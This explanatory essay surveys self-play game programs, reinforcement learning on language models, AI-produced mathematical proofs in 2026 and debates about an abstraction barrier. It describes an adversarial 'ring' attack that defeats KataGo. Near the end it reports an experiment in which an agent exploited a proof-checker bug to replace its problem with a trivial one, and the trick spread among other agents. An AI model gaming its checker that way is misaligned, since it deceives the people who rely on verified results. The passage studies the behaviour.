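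*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that drops some of these assumptions. It doesn't use symmetry, and it allows for draws. Separate copies learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with nearly the same settings. Chess suits a convolutional network less well than Go does, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero still beat the leading chess program Stockfish in 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo.

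AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, also notes this slight advantage. But AlphaZero had played 21 million training games, more than four times as many as its opponent, so the extra training may have made up for not using the board's symmetry.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaces the simulator in the search with a model it learns itself. The model predicts rewards, good moves and the eventual result, and its internal states don't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

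| Assumption | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of the board | yes | no | no |
| No draws | yes | no | no |
| Two opposing players | yes | yes | no |
| Rules and simulator for the search | yes | yes | no |
| Convolutional network | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes |
| No secret information, as in poker | yes | yes | yes |
| A definite winner or score | yes | yes | yes |

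MuZero's model replaced the rules only inside the search. The real game still enforced them and provided the score. MuZero also needed far more practice than people, who start with assumptions about objects and goals. Even a version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

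A program can beat people without knowing anything new if it applies familiar ideas and calculates further ahead than they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was not trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

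They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play to others. The researchers looked for a v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. In other words, the concept had to be more strongly present in the plan that AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

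This gave the researchers many candidate concepts. They first kept only those whose examples helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of what was left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

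| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet bishop move that provokes a small weakness near the opposing king. Several moves later, it gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain. The grandmaster had played a more natural developing move.

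The study is small and has no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. Another limitation is that "solved" means the player chose AlphaZero's move. Still, the results are decent evidence that self-play led to ideas outside the human tradition. The players picked up some of these ideas from a few examples, so those ideas were not beyond human understanding.

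Other concepts may be harder to translate. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop shows that human concepts become harder to detect in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show what the network uses instead.

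### The ring that Go programs miss

Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play has not. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo and let the adversary use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Putnam's proof also involves an opponent that can run its victim's program, but the adversary against KataGo had to search for a weakness.

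A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

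One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs. Nobody has tried it on the original AlphaGo Zero, but a separate group beat a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move in 65% of games.

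In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in a small share of its training games. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it regained much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences, one of which was to train it against nine successive adversaries.

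| Defended program | Simulations per move | Win rate of a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with more ring training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more ring training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The attack on the last of these programs used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are just as easy to defend against. The programs had trained on many examples of rings without learning the general idea.

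The convolutional network was an obvious possible cause, since its filters cover small patches of the board and a ring can be large. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced it with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached professional level but could still be beaten with the ring. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose a shared mistake. This resembles Li and Teng's result that a predictor can have a tiny average error and still fail badly in rare environments.

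### The bitter lesson and its limits

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but general methods gain more as computation gets cheaper. He advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, rather than the ideas themselves.

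Between AlphaGo and MuZero, DeepMind removed the human games, then the built-in knowledge of the board's symmetry, then the simulator, and the programs played as well as before or better. Human knowledge of Go helped the programs learn but wasn't necessary, and at the highest level it probably held them back.

These systems arguably exchanged human assumptions for other ones. A convolutional network, for example, builds in a human idea about space. That assumption seems fairly harmless, since AlphaZero mastered chess with a convolutional network, which suits chess poorly, and a transformer can also learn Go. The choice of training opponents matters more. Self-play in effect assumes that a player who can beat copies of itself can beat anyone, which the ring attack disproves.

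All these programs also depended on fast practice with a clear result. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how wide a range of problems Sutton's lesson applies to. AlphaGo Zero spent only about 0.4 seconds on each move in self-play, so it could lose millions of games as it learned. A program can't learn surgery that way, and a simulated patient would be based on its designers' beliefs about the human body.

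Sutton's supporters can answer that an even more general method, such as training against a large and varied population of players, would fix the weakness to the ring. Wang and colleagues also suggest this. It may work, but a person or program would have to choose the opponents, and no finite population contains every strategy.

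## Language models: from human text to results that people did not have

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage gives a model new abilities. In the autumn of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved many open problems in mathematics, some of them against experts' expectations.

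### What a text predictor takes from its writers

In the first stage, pretraining, the model trains on trillions of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its average log loss, a measure of prediction error, is lowest when each token's probability matches how often writers continue such a passage with that token.

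To get close to that, the model has to learn the distinctions that writers use. People who mention a glass at the edge of a table often go on to mention it falling, so it helps to keep track of objects and where they are. Writers call emeralds green and almost never grue, so the model also learns the human answer to Goodman's puzzle, although nobody stated it as a rule.

A language model learns human opinions in the same way. Until 2026, many researchers expected that someone would find a way to multiply large n × n matrices in about n² steps. This guess turned out to be wrong, but a perfect predictor of their writing would have repeated it.

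Predicting human text can require abilities that the writers lacked. Suppose a web page gives a 200-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that is given the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is very hard. Human text therefore gives a model human concepts to start with, but doesn't limit it to human ability.

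### One in a thousand and one in a trillion

The second relevant stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less probable.

According to the support argument, reinforcement learning can't take a model far from where it started. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a positive probability. Only answers that the model produces can earn a reward, so training can't reinforce an answer that it never produces.

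Suppose a model solves one problem in one attempt out of a thousand. It has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 693 attempts, and a million attempts provide about a thousand successes to learn from. Suppose it solves another problem in one attempt out of a trillion. A million attempts then have a one in a million chance of including a success. At a million attempts a day, the model would need about 1,900 years to have an even chance of succeeding once.

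A common form of the training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, so a probability of zero stays at zero. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. That raises a success rate of one in a thousand to 96%, but a rate of one in a trillion only to one in 45 million. In the second case, a real training run would not achieve even that increase, because the model would produce no correct answers to learn from.

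The argument has two gaps. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so no answer is strictly impossible for them, and the limit is practical. The argument also treats each problem separately, while a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the one-in-a-trillion problem takes four steps, and the model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. If the training set also contains problems that each need only one of these steps, training might raise the success rate for each step to 90%. The model would then get all four right 66% of the time, without ever being rewarded for the full solution.

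### Counting what a model can do in many tries

Researchers test whether this happens by comparing models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once.

In an invented example, a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

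| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the original model can solve more problems if it gets enough tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested several model families and training algorithms on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when k was small, and the base models (the models before this training) did better when k was large. The base models also already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning with reasonable probability. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

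Some of the base models' successes after many tries may have been luck. Many contest problems have a whole number below 1,000 as their answer, and random guessing would find such an answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. But the comparison of the lines of reasoning supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on lucky guesses.

A second 2025 paper, *The Invisible Leash*, formalized the support argument and then counted the correct answers that models gained and lost in training. The losses generally outnumbered the gains. Training sometimes made the models less certain about each next token, yet their final answers became less varied.

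ProRL, a project at the chip company Nvidia from the same year, reported the opposite. Its researchers trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems in areas including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They kept the model from settling on a few answers by penalising drift from a reference model and periodically replacing that reference with a newer copy of the model being trained. The trained model's success rate on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, and it succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve still shrank.

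*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains part of the conflict by following individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on the problems that were hardest for the base model, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's level. Yue and colleagues' totals are therefore consistent with real gains hidden by larger losses.

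*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports the explanation based on steps, arguing that training makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve sometimes, and that the model then combines them into lines of reasoning the base model did not have. The evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and concluded that training had built these behaviours from scratch. However, the features may have existed earlier for some other purpose. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that in arithmetic, training changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of errors.

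The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, but describes a rough consensus that the result depends on how close a task is to what the base model can do. Theoretical work partly supports this. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), earlier work showed that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers enough probability. The support argument should have made this claim. A model can improve far beyond its starting ability if its training problems get harder gradually, but it hardly improves if the series has a large gap in difficulty.

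### An answer that experts did not expect

Nearly all these experiments used problems with known solutions. Open problems are a better test of whether a model can go beyond what people know. The most discussed open problem solved in 2026 concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers.

Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had brought the upper limit down to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

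In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released another, which shows that ω is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two square matrices with a million rows therefore takes about 32 trillion operations. It would have taken one trillion if ω were 2, as expected.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the result the next day in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that ω = 2. He had doubted it only because he saw no strong argument either way. He was more shocked that anyone could prove a lower limit above 2 at all, which he had expected to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

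Another result was the opposite of what most people in the field had expected, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently with help from a suitable source of yes-or-no answers, and OpenAI's model proved that it can. The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Experts had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true.

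So a system that started from human text can reach conclusions that most human experts would have thought unlikely. But mathematicians always treated ω = 2 as a guess. They gave other values some probability, so good evidence could change their minds, as it could for the agent that gave an unfamiliar theory a weight of 1%. The model's evidence was also a proof, which mathematicians already accepted as a standard. Giving up something that people consider beyond question would be a bigger step, and none of these results required it.

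### Old tools and new ones

The October proof relies on the fact that polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications of numbers. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, 199 multiplications are enough, rather than 10,000, one for every pair of coefficients. This is because the product has only 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points determine all of them. The proof packs matrix multiplications into polynomial ones. In one step, it multiplies a polynomial by a single long one and extracts three shorter products. Two come from the lowest and highest coefficients of the long polynomial, and an approximation that becomes exact in the limit makes the third possible.

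Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) write in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the proof uses new ideas, and Aaronson calls the approach completely different from the one behind earlier records. Amanov and colleagues also restate the proof in a framework that Strassen published in 1988, extend it to other number systems, and show that no combination of its ingredients can get below 9/4. A week later, Pass (2026) replaced the proof's indirect reasoning with an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Within a month, therefore, people understood the method well enough to improve on it.

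The November proof starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4. According to Maier, it then uses this algorithm to repeatedly shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Each node in these networks reads at most three bits. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and repeated shrinking would eventually go below it, so the algorithm can't exist.

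That theorem seems important in its own right. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the theorem answered a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new methods in OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 families of problems. Xie picked 38 families with well-known problems, had an AI model read the proofs and search the literature for earlier versions of their main ideas, and gave each a provisional verdict. Here are some of the verdicts.

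| Result | Main idea | Xie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ω is at most 9/4 | Limits from polynomial multiplication | new for this purpose |
| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | A code that hides extra symbols from an honest player | new |
| Thompson's group F, a much-studied algebraic structure, is not "amenable" | A 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points | new use, leaning new |
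| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Number theory from the 1970s, combined with other known tools | combination, leaning new |
| Fluids under a suitable force can carry out any computation | Known constructions, with some changes | incremental |

The most common pattern was to apply an established theorem to a subject where nobody had used it before. Xie also found that some ideas, including part of the proof about ω, were close to earlier work that the papers did not cite. These judgments depend on how thorough the searches were, so some ideas judged new may resemble earlier work that the searches missed.

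Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, had a stronger reaction to its proof. In messages Aaronson quotes, she describes a "completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness". She also complains that the paper is almost unreadable without an AI's help, so part of the strangeness may come from bad writing. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code.

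Human mathematicians also usually combine known tools, so combining old parts doesn't show that a system is limited by human methods. If people had all the parts for forty years but never put them together, the combination was still new. However, nobody has found a proof whose parts don't recognisably derive from human work.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, with full solutions to 63% of those. A result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the trained model must have found these proofs with a probability far above one in a trillion. OpenAI hasn't released the base model, so nobody outside the company can tell how often that model would have found them, and these results can't settle the argument about pass@k.

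### Why proof checkers matter

A person who grades a surprising answer may mark it wrong because it is surprising, so a model that learned only from such grades would learn to agree with its graders. A proof checker accepts a proof if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects it otherwise, whatever value the proof gives for ω.

The best-known checker is Lean, a programming language for proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days, so mathematicians would have had little hope of confirming it without a checker.

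Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October problems came with complete Lean certificates. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers that had no certificate because of a sign error. Separate proofs of the same result also help confirm it. A few days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This conjecture from the 1970s says that one formula for combining the entries of a matrix is much harder to compute than another that looks very similar. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different estimates of how much harder it is.

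A checker certifies only the statement it receives, so people still have to make sure the statement expresses what they meant. Models under pressure to succeed may also look for faults in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents protested, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

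### The abstraction barrier

AI systems can go beyond human conclusions and methods more easily than human concepts. The number 9/4, matrices and multiplication are human ideas, and people had been asking about ω for half a century before a machine produced an answer. *From AGI to ASI* discusses the possibility that AI systems trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond the concepts in it. It calls this the abstraction barrier and credits the hypothesis to one of its authors, Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality.

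The paper supports the idea with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that this model could arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models learned such concepts from people, who took millennia to develop them by observing the world and testing their ideas.

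They are probably right about general relativity, but the test is unfair because no person went from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries and a great many experiments. Newton had only pre-Newtonian books, other people's observations of the planets and his own experiments to learn from. A fairer test is whether the model could take one step like Newton's if it had the same observations. Researchers could try this by training a model only on text from before some discovery, although far less text survives from earlier centuries.

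Lerchner's argument also depends on what counts as experience. If experience means consciousness, it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim, but if it means contact with the world, engineers can give a machine sensors and let it run experiments. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games and developed ideas that grandmasters lacked, though a defender of the argument can reply that people had already turned chess into symbols and rules.

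The mathematical results count against a strict version of the barrier. Proofs in the October release define new objects and use them to reason. Xie describes one of these, a lemma about simplified circuits, and used it to prove a theorem that was not in the release. Because the lemma helped prove something else, it counts as a real concept, even if it is a small one.

But Xie found no new conjecture, and no new theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two ideas that reorganised large parts of modern geometry and number theory. This is weak evidence of a limit, because OpenAI gave its model questions that people had already asked, and answering those doesn't require a new theory if existing tools are enough. Xie also looked at only about a tenth of the families.

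Training may nevertheless favour proofs over concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminary ideas are in place. Most of the value was in those ideas, though they prove nothing by themselves. A proof checker rewards a model for proving the theorem, but rewards the ideas only if the model needs them for that proof, however useful they might be to somebody else twenty years later.

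Genewein and colleagues don't treat the barrier as final. They think that even if it held each system at about human level, large groups of fast systems could still go far beyond that level. They suggest that removing the barrier may require systems to form concepts directly from sensor data and test them against the world.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton had proposed much the same remedy in 2025, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn soon mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, instead of from human text. In their version of the thought experiment, a model trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making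 predictions and seeing them fail.

Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement limits what an agent can learn when it supplies the reward, because the agent can't discover a better plan if the person grading the plan doesn't recognise that it is better. They would base the reward on measured results instead, such as a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material. Their example of this approach is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs in formal language and then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

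AlphaProof also illustrates an objection, since it began with human proofs. By the support argument, an agent that learns only from its own actions in a world as complicated as ours might go years without a success to learn from. Starting from human text makes early successes much more likely. A system that starts this way can still revise what it learned, but it will first try what people would think to try.

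Somebody also has to choose which results to measure. An agent rewarded for lowering a patient's heart rate may learn to do so in ways that harm the patient. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users guide the choice and correct it as they go. This would probably make the system safer, but it would bring back some of the human judgement they wanted to remove.

Such agents would also have to wait for real experiments to finish. Silver and Sutton see this as a possible advantage for safety, because it would limit how fast the agents could improve.
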